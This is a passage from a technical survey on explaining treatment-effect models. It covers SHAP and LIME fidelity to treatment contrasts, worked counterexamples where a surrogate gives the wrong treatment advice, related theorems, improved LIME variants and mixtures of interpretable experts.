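The prognostic part can also affect the size of the benefit. Many models of a yes-or-no outcome are linear in the log odds. The interaction part alone still determines which treatment is better, because higher log odds always mean a higher probability. But an interaction part of 0.2 raises a 50% chance of recovery to 55%, and a 5% chance only to 6%. A patient might accept side effects for a gain of five percentage points but not for a gain of one. To advise her, the doctor needs the value of the prognostic part, but not an explanation of how the model computed it.

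### Has the model learned the contrast?

Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, argue for explaining the estimated treatment effect directly. They also tested whether such explanations identify the tailoring variables, which they call "predictive". They took real characteristics from four datasets, with 39 to 100 variables each, and generated artificial treatments and outcomes, so they knew which variables were prognostic and which were tailoring. They trained several kinds of neural network and measured what share of each explanation's weight fell on the true tailoring variables.

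When the tailoring effects were weak compared with the prognostic ones, as researchers usually expect in practice, the explanations often attributed changes in the treatment effect to prognostic variables. A single outcome model with treatment as one of its inputs, the f(x, t) of the earlier sections, did worst. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that this is because it has to learn every difference in effect through interactions with that one input, while the other models either have separate parts for each treatment or model the effect itself.

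The single model's errors were hard to detect from its accuracy. When tailoring effects were weak, it had the smallest error in predicting the effect, because a model that predicts almost no effect for anyone is then nearly right. So a low error doesn't guarantee that the model can identify which patients benefit. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) warns that mistaking a prognostic marker for a tailoring one can lead to ineffective or even harmful recommendations.

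### Dividing up the estimated effect

*Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers* (2025) described the overlap between modelling treatment effects and explaining machine learning as largely unexplored. Several methods now combine the two. Some use models whose treatment contrast is simple by design, such as *B-SLIM* (2026), which has an exact formula for its Shapley values. Others produce a flexible estimate first and then explain it.

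In *CAS*, Georgiades and Varnava (2026) propose the Causal Attribution Score. For several treatments given together, its basic version takes the difference between a patient's expected outcome with all of them and with none, and uses Shapley values to divide that difference among the treatments. A treatment's score is the absolute value of its share divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the shares. In simulations with three treatments and known effects, the mean error in the scores was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that considered each treatment's effect on its own. The advantage disappeared when the treatments' effects simply added up.

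A second version, Feature-CAS, is for a single treatment. It estimates the treatment's effect on each person with a random forest, then uses SHAP to divide that estimate among the person's characteristics. Georgiades and Varnava compared it with SHAP and LIME explanations of an outcome model on two economic datasets. One relates eligibility for a workplace pension plan to the savings of 9,915 people. The other comes from an experiment, with 5,099 participants, that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work. In each dataset, they used only people's characteristics to pick the most typical person, so that the choice would not favor any method. The table lists the leading variables for each of these two people.

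| Dataset | SHAP on the outcome | LIME on the outcome | Feature-CAS on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension plan | Private retirement account, income | Private retirement account, income | Income, private retirement account, company pension |
| Job bonus | Under 35, local job market, quarter of enrolment | Black, over 54, under 35 | One dependent, female, quarter of enrolment |

For the pension plan, the same two variables rank highest in all three lists. For the bonus, the explanation of the effect shares only the enrolment quarter with SHAP and nothing with LIME. Across the population, having exactly one dependent ranks 13th in the SHAP ranking of the outcome but 2nd in the ranking of the effect. In the pension data, holding a private retirement account ranks 2nd for the outcome and 7th for the effect.

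These shifts show that the two kinds of explanation can differ a great deal on real data, but not that the Feature-CAS rankings are correct, since nobody knows the true tailoring variables in either dataset. The estimated effects were also unstable. For the typical person in the bonus data, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run, but averaged −0.155 over five reruns with different random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.120. SHAP can divide any of these estimates exactly among the features, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

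### Separating single variables from combinations

SHAP gives each variable one number, which mixes what the variable does alone with what it does in combination. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist keep the two apart. Their method, which Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, call CausalTreeHFD, explains a causal forest, an ensemble of trees that estimates the treatment effect by comparing treated and untreated people who fall into the same branches. The decomposition writes the estimated effect τ(x) as

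τ(x) = τ₀ + Σ τⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ τⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

with a constant, one curve for each variable and one surface for each pair. The pair term τⱼₖ must average zero whenever either variable is held fixed, so it holds only what the single curves can't account for. A standard causal forest pools its trees before it computes an effect, which makes its output hard to split. CausalTreeHFD computes an effect in each tree, decomposes each tree by least squares and averages the pieces.

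Patinier and colleagues tested it on three simulated problems:

- With eight independent variables and 5,000 people, where treatment worked only if two variables were both positive, the decomposition captured 91% of the variation in the true effect. A linear summary captured 40%, and SHAP did as well as the new method.
- With correlated variables and an effect proportional to the product of two of them, it captured only 41%, although it reproduced 96% of the variation in the forest's own estimates.
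- With 20 correlated variables and 10,000 people, it captured 62% of the variation in the true effect. It recovered the pair term better than SHAP did, with an R² of 0.40 against 0.35.

The gap between 96% and 41% shows how such a chart can mislead readers. The explanation had high fidelity to the forest's treatment contrast, but the forest had missed most of the true variation in that contrast.

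In real data on quitting smoking and weight gain, starting weight accounted for 51% of the variation in the estimated effect, years of smoking for 12%, and height for 10%. In a survey experiment, people were much less likely to object to spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", and political views accounted for 52% of the variation in the effect of this wording. Patinier and colleagues caution that the method needs large samples and gives no measure of uncertainty, so the patterns it finds in a small dataset may be only noise.

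### Testing whether a variable matters at all

A ranking of biomarkers always puts one first, even when the treatment works equally well for everyone. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated that case with 30 biomarkers. A fair method would put each biomarker first in about 3% of runs. SHAP values from a random forest put some continuous biomarkers first in around 15% of runs, because the forest itself favoured continuous variables over categorical ones.

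Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, provide a statistical test of the hypothesis that a variable has no importance for anyone's treatment effect. The hypothesis concerns the true effect in the population, whatever model an analyst has fitted. Importance can be defined in different ways. Let τ(V) be the expected effect for a patient given only the variables in the set V.

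- Keep-one-in importance is τ({j}) − τ(∅), the change from learning variable j when nothing else is known.
- Leave-one-out importance is τ(all) − τ(all except j), the change from learning j when everything else is known.
- Shapley importance averages such changes over all orders, as SHAP does.

Leave-one-out and keep-one-in importance can disagree. Creatinine and the estimated filtration rate carry nearly the same information, so each has a leave-one-out importance close to zero even if kidney function decides the treatment. Keep-one-in importance fails when a raised marker means benefit for men and equal harm for women, because knowing the marker without the patient's sex changes nothing on average.

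In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the test controlled false positives but often missed real effects in the smaller samples. Morzywołek and colleagues then applied it to 597 previously infected participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The outcome was the level of neutralizing antibodies against an Omicron strain on day 43. Of six variables, country and the antibody level before vaccination showed evidence of importance on the keep-one-in and Shapley measures. The vaccine raised antibodies more in people who started with low levels.

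### What a ranking leaves out

That result isn't a reason to withhold the vaccine from anyone, because a tailoring variable may change only the size of a benefit, as *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022) also points out. Most rankings combine quantitative interactions, which change only the size of an effect, with qualitative ones, which reverse its direction, but *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) includes an importance measure that scores the two separately.

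Even a ranking of variables that do reverse the advice doesn't show the values at which the advice changes. We can compare our 70-year-old, whose c is 1, with another patient of the same age whose c is 0.5.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average contrast in the reference group | 3 | 3 |
| Creatinine's contribution | −1.5 | −4 |
| Creatinine's share of the explanation | 100% | 100% |
| Treatment contrast | +1.5 | −1 |
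| Advice | Treat | Don't treat |

Creatinine ranks first for both patients, with the same 100% share, but the advice is opposite. Adding a minus sign to the share wouldn't help, because creatinine lowers the contrast for both. A doctor can tell the two cases apart only by adding the contribution, in points, to the average contrast. Georgiades and Varnava therefore say that anyone choosing an action must keep the raw, signed effects.

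The doctor also needs the switching point, the value at which the advice changes. In a local rule, it comes from setting the interaction part to zero and solving for one variable with the others held fixed:

xⱼ* = −(ψ₀ + Σ over k ≠ j of ψₖxₖ) / ψⱼ.

For creatinine, the switching point is 4/5, or 0.8. Patients at 0.75 and 0.1 get the same advice, but a repeat blood test could easily reverse it for the patient at 0.75. With more than one tailoring variable, the switching point differs between patients. If a second drug added 2 points to the treatment's benefit, the advice for patients on that drug would switch at 1.2.

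Some explanations already identify changes that would reverse a prediction. *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (2025) lists the changes in symptom scores that would move a patient from one predicted class of antidepressant to another, with the anxiety score held fixed. But the model predicts which class doctors prescribe, so its prediction may switch at different scores from those at which another class would help the patient more.

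Unlike the percentages of variation, the curves in a Hoeffding decomposition can also show where an effect changes sign. A linear local rule gives the switching point directly, but only within its neighbourhood. If an analyst fitted the rule to cases with c between 0.9 and 1.1, the switching point of 0.8 would be an extrapolation, and the black-box model might change its advice at a different value or not at all.

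## When is a local approximation true to the model?

A local surrogate relies on the fact that a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error. For a model f with one input and a patient at x₀,

f(x₀ + h) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀) · h + ½ f″(c) · h²,

where h is the distance from the patient and c is some point between x₀ and x₀ + h. The first two terms describe the straight line that touches the curve at the patient, and the last term is that line's error. If the curvature f″ is never larger than M within a distance r of the patient, the error there is at most ½Mr². Take a model of risk with M = 0.4 for creatinine in mg/dL. Within 0.5 mg/dL of the patient the line is off by at most 5 percentage points, and within 0.25 mg/dL by at most 1.25 points. Halving the neighbourhood cuts the bound to a quarter.

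The same reasoning applies to the treatment contrast, Δ(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0). The error on the contrast depends on how much the contrast curves, not on how much the prognostic part does. This error affects the choice of treatment only if it is large enough to change the contrast's sign. If a surrogate estimates the contrast at 3 points and its error is at most 2, the surrogate and the model must lead to the same treatment.

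### Where straight lines fail

Taylor's theorem assumes a smooth model, and many clinical models aren't smooth. A random forest's predictions, for example, change in steps. Suppose the predicted risk jumps by 20 points at a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL and is flat on either side. For a patient at exactly 1.5, the least-squares line through all values within w of 1.5 has a slope of 15/w points per mg/dL, which is 15 for w = 1, 30 for w = 0.5 and 60 for w = 0.25. The slope keeps growing as w shrinks because the model has no slope at that point.

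Interactions cause a different failure. Suppose the contrast is x₁ · x₂, with both variables ranging from −1 to 1, so that the treatment helps when they have the same sign and harms when the signs differ. For a patient at (0, 0), the best linear fit over any square centred on her has zero for both coefficients and predicts a contrast of zero everywhere, although the two variables together determine every recommendation. The surrogate would need x₁ · x₂ as a term.

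Shrinking the neighbourhood reduces the error from curvature, but a neighbourhood can be too small. A random forest's prediction is constant between steps, so a surrogate fitted there matches the model perfectly but has coefficients of zero apart from the intercept. If the neighbourhood is made up of real patients, it may also contain too few of them. A linear surrogate with ten variables, a treatment term and all the treatment interactions has 22 coefficients, including the intercept, so it can usually fit any 22 patients exactly, whatever the model does between them.

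With synthetic patients, a narrow neighbourhood can make the fit noisy. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that LIME becomes less stable at small kernel widths such as 0.25, because copies even slightly away from the patient lose nearly all their weight. For example, 5,000 copies might be made by adding standard normal noise to ten standardized variables, then weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the patient. At σ = 0.25, their total weight is roughly 0.0001 times that of the patient's own record, and the few copies that happen to be nearest determine the slopes.

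LIME avoids this with a very large default width of ¾√n for n variables, which is more than 1 for any model with at least two variables. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a fit of that width isn't truly local. In the ten-variable calculation, the default is about 2.4, and an average copy keeps more than a fifth of the full weight.

### A nearly perfect fit that gives the wrong advice

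A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions almost exactly and still get the treatment wrong. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, let t be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let larger outcomes be better. The model is

f(x, t) = 10x + t · τ(x),

where τ(x) is +1 within 0.1 of zero and −1 elsewhere. The treatment helps a narrow group in the middle and harms everyone else. For a patient at x = 0 the model's contrast is +1, so it recommends treatment.

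Now fit a linear surrogate that includes a treatment interaction, with terms for x, t and t · x. For untreated cases it is exactly right, since the model is the line 10x. For treated cases it has to approximate τ with a line. The function τ is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat and sits at the average value of τ,

0.1 · (+1) + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.8.

The surrogate's contrast is therefore −0.8 for everyone, including the patient at zero, and its advice to her is the opposite of the model's.

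The usual measure of fit gives no warning. The variance of τ around its average is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. It affects only the treated half of the cases, so the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.18. The total variance of f is 33.67, nearly all of it from the prognostic term 10x. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that it reproduces, is

1 − 0.18 / 33.67 ≈ 0.995.

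Suppose the analyst now narrows the neighbourhood to cases within w of the patient, all with equal weight.

| w | R² on the outcome | Surrogate's contrast at x = 0 (model: +1) | Surrogate's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | −0.80 | Don't treat |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | −0.60 | Don't treat |
| 0.3 | 0.872 | −0.33 | Don't treat |
| 0.15 | 0.636 | +0.33 | Treat |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | +1.00 | Treat |

From the first row to the fourth, R² falls while the contrast improves. A wide neighbourhood contains a lot of variation in 10x, which a line fits easily, so R² is high despite the error on the treatment effect. An analyst who tried only the first four widths and kept the one with the highest R² would choose the worst explanation of the four.

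### Measuring fidelity on the treatment choice

The remedy is to measure fidelity on the contrast and on the decision. Write Δf for the model's contrast and Δg for the surrogate's, and let π(z) be the weight of a case z in the neighbourhood. Two measures follow:

- contrast error = √[ Σ π(z) · (Δf(z) − Δg(z))² / Σ π(z) ]
- decision fidelity = Σ π(z) · 1{Δf(z) and Δg(z) have the same sign} / Σ π(z)

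Both measures need the model's prediction for each case under both treatments, which is easy to get from an outcome model. In the example with w = 1, the contrast error is 0.6, which is large when every true contrast has size 1. The R² computed on the contrast is zero because the surrogate does no better than a constant. Fitting the surrogate directly to Δf would give the same contrast of −0.8, but the analyst would see an R² of zero instead of the 0.995 from the outcome fit.

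Decision fidelity can also mislead if it is reported only as an average. In the example it is 90%, because the model recommends no treatment in 90% of cases and the surrogate recommends none in all of them. In the other 10%, where the model recommends treatment, it is 0%. An analyst should report decision fidelity separately for each recommended treatment, and check the sign for the patient whose recommendation needs explaining.

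Fidelity is also separate from stability, which is how little an explanation changes when it is recomputed or when the patient's data change slightly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures stability by computing a patient's coefficients several times from random perturbations and averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of results. The cosine is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. The paper's "regularity" measure compares the patient's coefficients with those of her nearest neighbours in the same way. A surrogate that returned the same coefficients for everybody would score perfectly on both measures. With w = 1, the surrogate in the example does almost exactly that, so its advice is very stable even though it is wrong.

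### What the benchmarks found

Qureshi and colleagues measured fidelity on four public health datasets of 520 to 26,284 records. They trained five kinds of model and chose the random forest to explain with LIME and SHAP because it had the best average rank on F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. Because they explained only one kind of model, differences between the explanations came from the explanation methods.

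Score fidelity here is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the forest's and the surrogate's predicted probabilities. Decision fidelity is the share of patients for whom the two give the same yes-or-no label. The table's last column gives the average rank correlation between LIME's and SHAP's top features, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity | LIME–SHAP rank agreement |
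|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.16 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.66 |

On diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), LIME's surrogate was off by about 17 percentage points on average and matched the forest's label only slightly more than half the time. On early-stage diabetes, the average error was larger, at 21 points, but the labels matched for 92% of patients. A plausible reason is that the forest's predictions were further from the 50% cut-off on early-stage diabetes, where it was right for 99% of patients. It was right for only 68% on retinopathy, so more of its predictions there were probably close to the cut-off. A 17-point error can change the label of a 55% prediction but not of a 95% one.

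Anchors struggled on the same dataset. The average rule for retinopathy needed 11 to 17 conditions and covered only 1% to 2% of cases.

The benchmark has several limits, most of which Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. The worst result came from the forest on retinopathy, where it ranked last of the five models by F1 and would be an unlikely choice. SHAP had a score fidelity of 1.000 throughout, but only because its contributions add up to a forest's prediction by construction. Agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't show that either is correct. No clinicians took part, and none of the four tasks was a choice between treatments. Still, many treatment contrasts are only a few points, so surrogate errors of 17 to 21 points could easily hide them unless the errors under the two treatments largely cancelled.

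The same study tested stability by adding a little random noise to each patient's data. LIME's coefficients moved by a total of 0.04 to 0.07 per patient and SHAP's contributions by 0.0002 to 0.013. The noise ignored categories and plausible ranges, so it doesn't represent real changes in a patient. One of the published before-and-after comparisons can't be correct. The patient's anchor required an age of at most 47.5 before noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added, and an age above 58 afterward. An anchor has to hold for the patient it explains, and noise that small can't add ten years.

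Explanations also change when the model does. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, used UK primary-care records of about 1.4 million people, of whom 0.6% developed lung cancer. They trained three kinds of model on samples of 13,460 people each. Half the people in the reference sample had lung cancer, and the share fell in steps to 0.6% in the others. For 100 test patients, they compared each model's ten most important features with those of the reference model. For both LIME and SHAP, fewer than 10% of the features ranked in the same position in both lists when the share was 0.6%. For one patient with lung cancer, age had a LIME coefficient of 0.15 under the reference model and 0.01 under the model trained at the 0.6% share.

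These figures don't measure fidelity, because they compare explanations of two different models, and each explanation may be correct for its own model. The measure is also strict, since moving the tenth feature to the top of a list changes every position and drops agreement to zero, even though the lists contain the same ten features. Because every sample was the same size, the number of cancer cases fell with their share, from 6,730 to 82, so some of the change may come from having so few cases. Rai and colleagues note that the balanced model inflates the predicted risks, so it isn't a standard of truth either. The practical lesson is only that the way an analyst balances the training data can change the reasons a doctor sees, even when every surrogate fits its model well.

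### What the theorems prove

Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of tabular LIME gives the exact value that the default coefficients approach as the number of synthetic patients grows. The result assumes that the model's output is bounded, that the software samples and weights binned values in its default way, and that the regression keeps every variable without a penalty. Because the sampled bins are independent, the coefficient of variable j takes a simple form:

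βⱼ = E_π[ f(z) | zⱼ in the patient's bin ] − E_π[ f(z) | zⱼ in another bin ],

where E_π is an average over synthetic patients that uses LIME's weights.

Drawing more synthetic patients brings the coefficients closer to this value, but the value may be far from the model's behaviour for the patient being explained. In the central example, quartile bins put a patient at x = 0.05 in the bin from 0 to 0.5. The model's contrast is +1 in the first fifth of that bin and −1 in the rest, so the average is −0.6. With unlimited sampling, LIME would give −0.6 for this patient, whose contrast is +1. The theorem covers only the default procedure, and versions that skip the binning or select features need their own analysis.

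*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that some feature scores can be an unreliable guide to how a model behaves near a patient. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Suppose a doctor uses a feature's score to judge whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the prediction. If the model could be any member of a rich enough family, such as piecewise linear functions with many pieces, then under mild conditions no way of reading the score guarantees a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, the total for random guessing.

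Suppose two models use creatinine as their only feature, both predict a risk of 0.12 at a creatinine of 1.5, and both have the same average prediction over the reference group. Completeness then gives creatinine the same score in both models at 1.5. Yet near that value, predicted risk may rise with creatinine in one model and fall in the other.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading for any particular model, and knowing that the model is close to linear would rule out the bad cases. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which lacks completeness. To avoid the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a small rise in creatinine would change the recommended treatment, one can raise the creatinine slightly and rerun the model under both treatments.

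Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients, all fit a simple function to the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem applies when no function in the simple family matches the model everywhere. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any function in the family can achieve over all inputs, then every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a worst-case error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

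In the central example, d is 1 for linear approximations of the contrast, because a line can't be close to +1 just inside the boundary at 0.1 and close to −1 just outside it. A surrogate that correctly gives +1 at zero is wrong by 2 for most other patients. But the bad neighbourhood in the theorem can lie anywhere, even among inputs that no patient has, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good explanation for the patients a clinic sees. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model belongs to the simple family. This is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't ensure a good approximation when the model is outside the family, as black-box models usually are.

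### Why independent perturbation creates impossible patients

A surrogate can also match the model closely on the wrong patients, since many of LIME's synthetic patients couldn't exist. Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ITL-LIME* that small datasets make this problem worse. Two correlated variables are enough to cause it. Suppose two standardized, normally distributed measurements have a correlation of 0.95. In 95% of real patients, they differ by less than 0.62 standard deviations. If a program draws them independently, they differ by more than that in about two thirds of the synthetic patients. With dozens of correlated measurements, almost every synthetic patient has at least one pair of values that would be rare in real patients.

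Two models could agree on every real patient and still get different explanations, because they extrapolate differently to the impossible synthetic patients used to fit the surrogate. A fidelity score computed on the same synthetic patients doesn't detect this, since it measures only how well the surrogate matches the model on them. Fidelity on held-out real patients near the patient being explained is more informative.

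### Better samples and better surrogates

Researchers have tried to improve LIME by changing where the cases come from, what kind of surrogate it fits, or both. The table gives the main gains from three recent methods. Each study used its own measure, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Method | Main change | Tested on | Result for LIME | Result for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE | Samples on both sides of the decision boundary | 18 neural networks, six datasets | Mean R² 0.502 | Mean R² 0.906 (best variant) |
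| HF-LIME | Samples close to the patient, bent surrogate | 15 models, five datasets | Baseline error | Error 64.8% lower |
| ITL-LIME | Real cases, some from a larger dataset | Eight models, four small datasets | F1 0.56 to 0.81 | F1 0.66 to 0.90 |

Like LORE, ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) fits its surrogate to cases on both sides of the decision boundary. It starts from 150 points near the patient. For each point, it searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, and then for the smallest change that flips it back. This produces a pair of points just either side of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to the 300 paired points.

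One of ABLE's variants had the highest R² for 16 of the 18 networks. Part of the gap may be because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small. The gain in stability was modest. When they added slight noise to a case, the average overlap between the top five features before and after was 0.932 for the most stable ABLE variant and 0.878 for LIME. Three of the four variants need the model's gradients, which a random forest doesn't have. The variant that only needs predictions had a mean R² of 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

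Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on classification, but one could apply it to treatment by using the recommended drug as the class. The boundary is then where the contrast crosses zero and the recommendation switches. ABLE would still fail for the patient at x = 0 in the central example because there are boundaries on both sides of her, at −0.1 and 0.1. A logistic regression that is linear in x can't recommend one treatment between those points and the other treatment on both sides.

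HF-LIME still fits the surrogate around the patient but allows it to be nonlinear. It draws cases directly from a ball around the patient, which avoids generating thousands of samples that would receive almost no weight. The surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − c), which is zero up to c and rises linearly after it.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared HF-LIME with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling but a linear surrogate. This helps separate the effect of the sampling from that of the curved surrogate. LEMON had 47% less error than LIME, and HF-LIME had 32% less than LEMON, so better sampling accounts for much of the gain. The curved surrogate didn't always help. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. The test cases came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME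 sample from, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.

Hinges could approximate the narrow treatment effect in the central example if the surrogate included interactions between hinges and treatment. But the fitting procedure adds terms to reduce error on the outcome, and little error remains when R² is already 0.995, so a stopping rule based on R² might end the search too early. Hinges are also harder to read than a single slope, and Shrestha and colleagues didn't test whether people could use them. The same concern applies to Bouyahia and Kalogeratos' method, which uses a decision tree with softened splits as the surrogate. They report better fidelity but more computation.

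ITL-LIME, like LIMIS, fits its surrogate to real patients. It is meant for a hospital or region that has too few records of its own but can use a larger dataset from elsewhere. The method groups the larger dataset into clusters, each represented by a real patient, and picks the cluster whose representative is closest to the patient being explained and has the same label. It adds that patient's nearest neighbours from the local data. An encoder, a neural network trained to recognize slightly altered versions of the same record, is used to weight each case by its similarity to that patient. The method then fits a linear surrogate to the local black-box model's predictions for all these cases.

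In one test, Raza and colleagues used ITL-LIME to explain diabetes models for the Virgin Islands (763 records) and Guam (523 records), drawing on 96,738 records from the mainland United States. They used 40 patients from each place. For one of the Virgin Islands models, F1, which here measures agreement with the black-box model's labels, was 0.692 with ITL-LIME and 0.606 with LIME. Removing the mainland records lowered F1 more than removing the encoder did. ITL-LIME also picked the same top three features in every repeated run. An older method that selects real cases by a fixed rule did too, so this stability probably comes from avoiding random perturbation.

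The borrowed patients are real, but the local model may never have seen anyone like them. Its predictions for mainland patients could be extrapolations too, if less extreme than those for impossible records. Raza and colleagues left running time for future work, although the method trains a new encoder for each explanation. (Another way to get realistic cases is to generate them with a variational autoencoder, as the mixture method in the next section does.)

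None of the three studies measured fidelity on a treatment contrast. ITL-LIME would be easy to extend to one, because an analyst can run the outcome model on each real case under each treatment and fit the surrogate to the difference. ABLE's and HF-LIME's large improvements in outcome R² and error may not apply to the contrast, because in the central example a surrogate's R² could rise from 0.64 to 0.995 while its advice changed from right to wrong.

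## How does a mixture of interpretable experts produce a patient's own rule?

A single straight line fits a model poorly when the model behaves differently within one neighbourhood. A mixture of experts replaces the line with several simple models and adds a gating network that assigns each case to one or more of them. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a mixture to tell vowels apart, and training split the task into parts that very simple experts could handle. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues use the same idea in LI-ITR to give each patient their own treatment rule.

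### Two experts in place of one line

Let x be the activity of an enzyme, spread evenly between −1 and 1 with 0 as the normal level. Suppose the treatment works best at normal activity and the contrast is

Δ(x) = 1 − 2|x|.

The treatment helps when x is between −0.5 and 0.5 and harms outside that range. The contrast has a slope of 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so a least-squares line through all the cases is flat at the average contrast, which is zero. The line therefore predicts no difference between the treatments for anyone.

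Two experts keep the slopes apart. Expert 1 is the line 1 + 2x and expert 2 is the line 1 − 2x. The gate has to give the left half to expert 1 and the right half to expert 2. In the version that Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, describe, the gate computes a score sₖ(x) for each expert, which is a linear function of the characteristics, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

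πₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / Σₗ exp(sₗ(x)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If s₁ − s₂ = −10x, expert 1's weight is 0.95 at x = −0.3, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.05 at x = 0.3. Larger scores make the change from one expert to the other sharper. If all the scores are zero, every case gets the same average of the experts.

The experts and the gate share one likelihood. For a value y that the mixture has to predict,

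p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · N(y | μₖ(x), σₖ²),

where μₖ(x) is expert k's prediction, σₖ is the spread of its errors and N is the normal density. Training adjusts everything together to make the observed values as probable as possible. Nobody labels the cases by expert. Instead, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate each expert's responsibility for a case, which is the expert's term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

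Suppose the gate starts with equal weights and both experts have σ = 0.5. At x = 0.6 the contrast is −0.2. Expert 2 predicts exactly that and expert 1 predicts 2.2, so expert 2's responsibility is over 99.9%. At x = 0.05 expert 2 predicts 0.9 and expert 1 predicts 1.1, and expert 2's responsibility is only 52%. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting the model, with the responsibilities as weights for each expert and the gate refit to predict the responsibilities from x.

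This likelihood compares each expert's prediction with y separately. If training compared only the blended prediction with y, two experts could be badly wrong in opposite directions and still produce a good blend, and neither would be worth interpreting on its own.

### Mixtures that replace the black box

An analyst can use a mixture as the predictive model, which leaves no black box to explain. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, with linear models and shallow trees as experts. After training, only the most probable expert makes the prediction for each case, so its formula shows exactly how the prediction was calculated. The training objective has separate penalties for unused experts and for experts whose predictions are too similar.

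Ismail and colleagues also tested the explanations by asking fifteen participants to judge how a shop's predicted sales would change if an input changed, for 77 cases in all. Participants were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanation and 42% with a SHAP explanation of a neural network. Guessing among the three possible answers (up, down or no change) would give about 33%. The comparison favours the mixture because the explanations described different models, and a set of linear formulas is easier to predict than a neural network. It also favours the mixture because SHAP contributions measure distance from a baseline, while the participants had to judge the effect of a change.

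A variant adds another gate in front to send difficult cases to an ordinary neural network. On the same sales data, the interpretable experts could handle about 40% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

The experts in a mixture can be different kinds of model. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines a shallow decision tree, a linear support vector machine and quadratic discriminant analysis. The tree suits regions where the classes split at thresholds, the support vector machine suits regions where a sloping line separates them, and quadratic discriminant analysis allows curved boundaries by modelling how the features vary together in each class.

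On five of eight real datasets, the mixture's best accuracy was within 2 percentage points of a random forest's. It was 6 points higher on one dataset, and 5 and 7 points lower on the other two. On two datasets a single expert received over 90% of the cases. When that happens, the procedure also trains that expert alone and reports the higher of the two accuracies, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

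The final prediction is a weighted average of all three experts' predictions, so the leading expert's rule doesn't fully explain it. Quadratic discriminant analysis is also hard to read with many variables, because even ten require 55 variances and covariances for each class. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people find the explanations useful.

### Mixtures that explain an existing model

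A mixture can also be a surrogate, trained on another model's predictions. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extracts simple models from an image classifier one at a time, using a procedure called "route, interpret, repeat".

1. Route: a gate either accepts an image for the current expert or passes it on.
2. Interpret: the expert learns to reproduce the classifier's output with logical rules about visible features, such as irregular streaks in a skin lesion.
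3. Repeat: a new network learns what the expert failed to reproduce, and the procedure starts again on that network with the images that remain.

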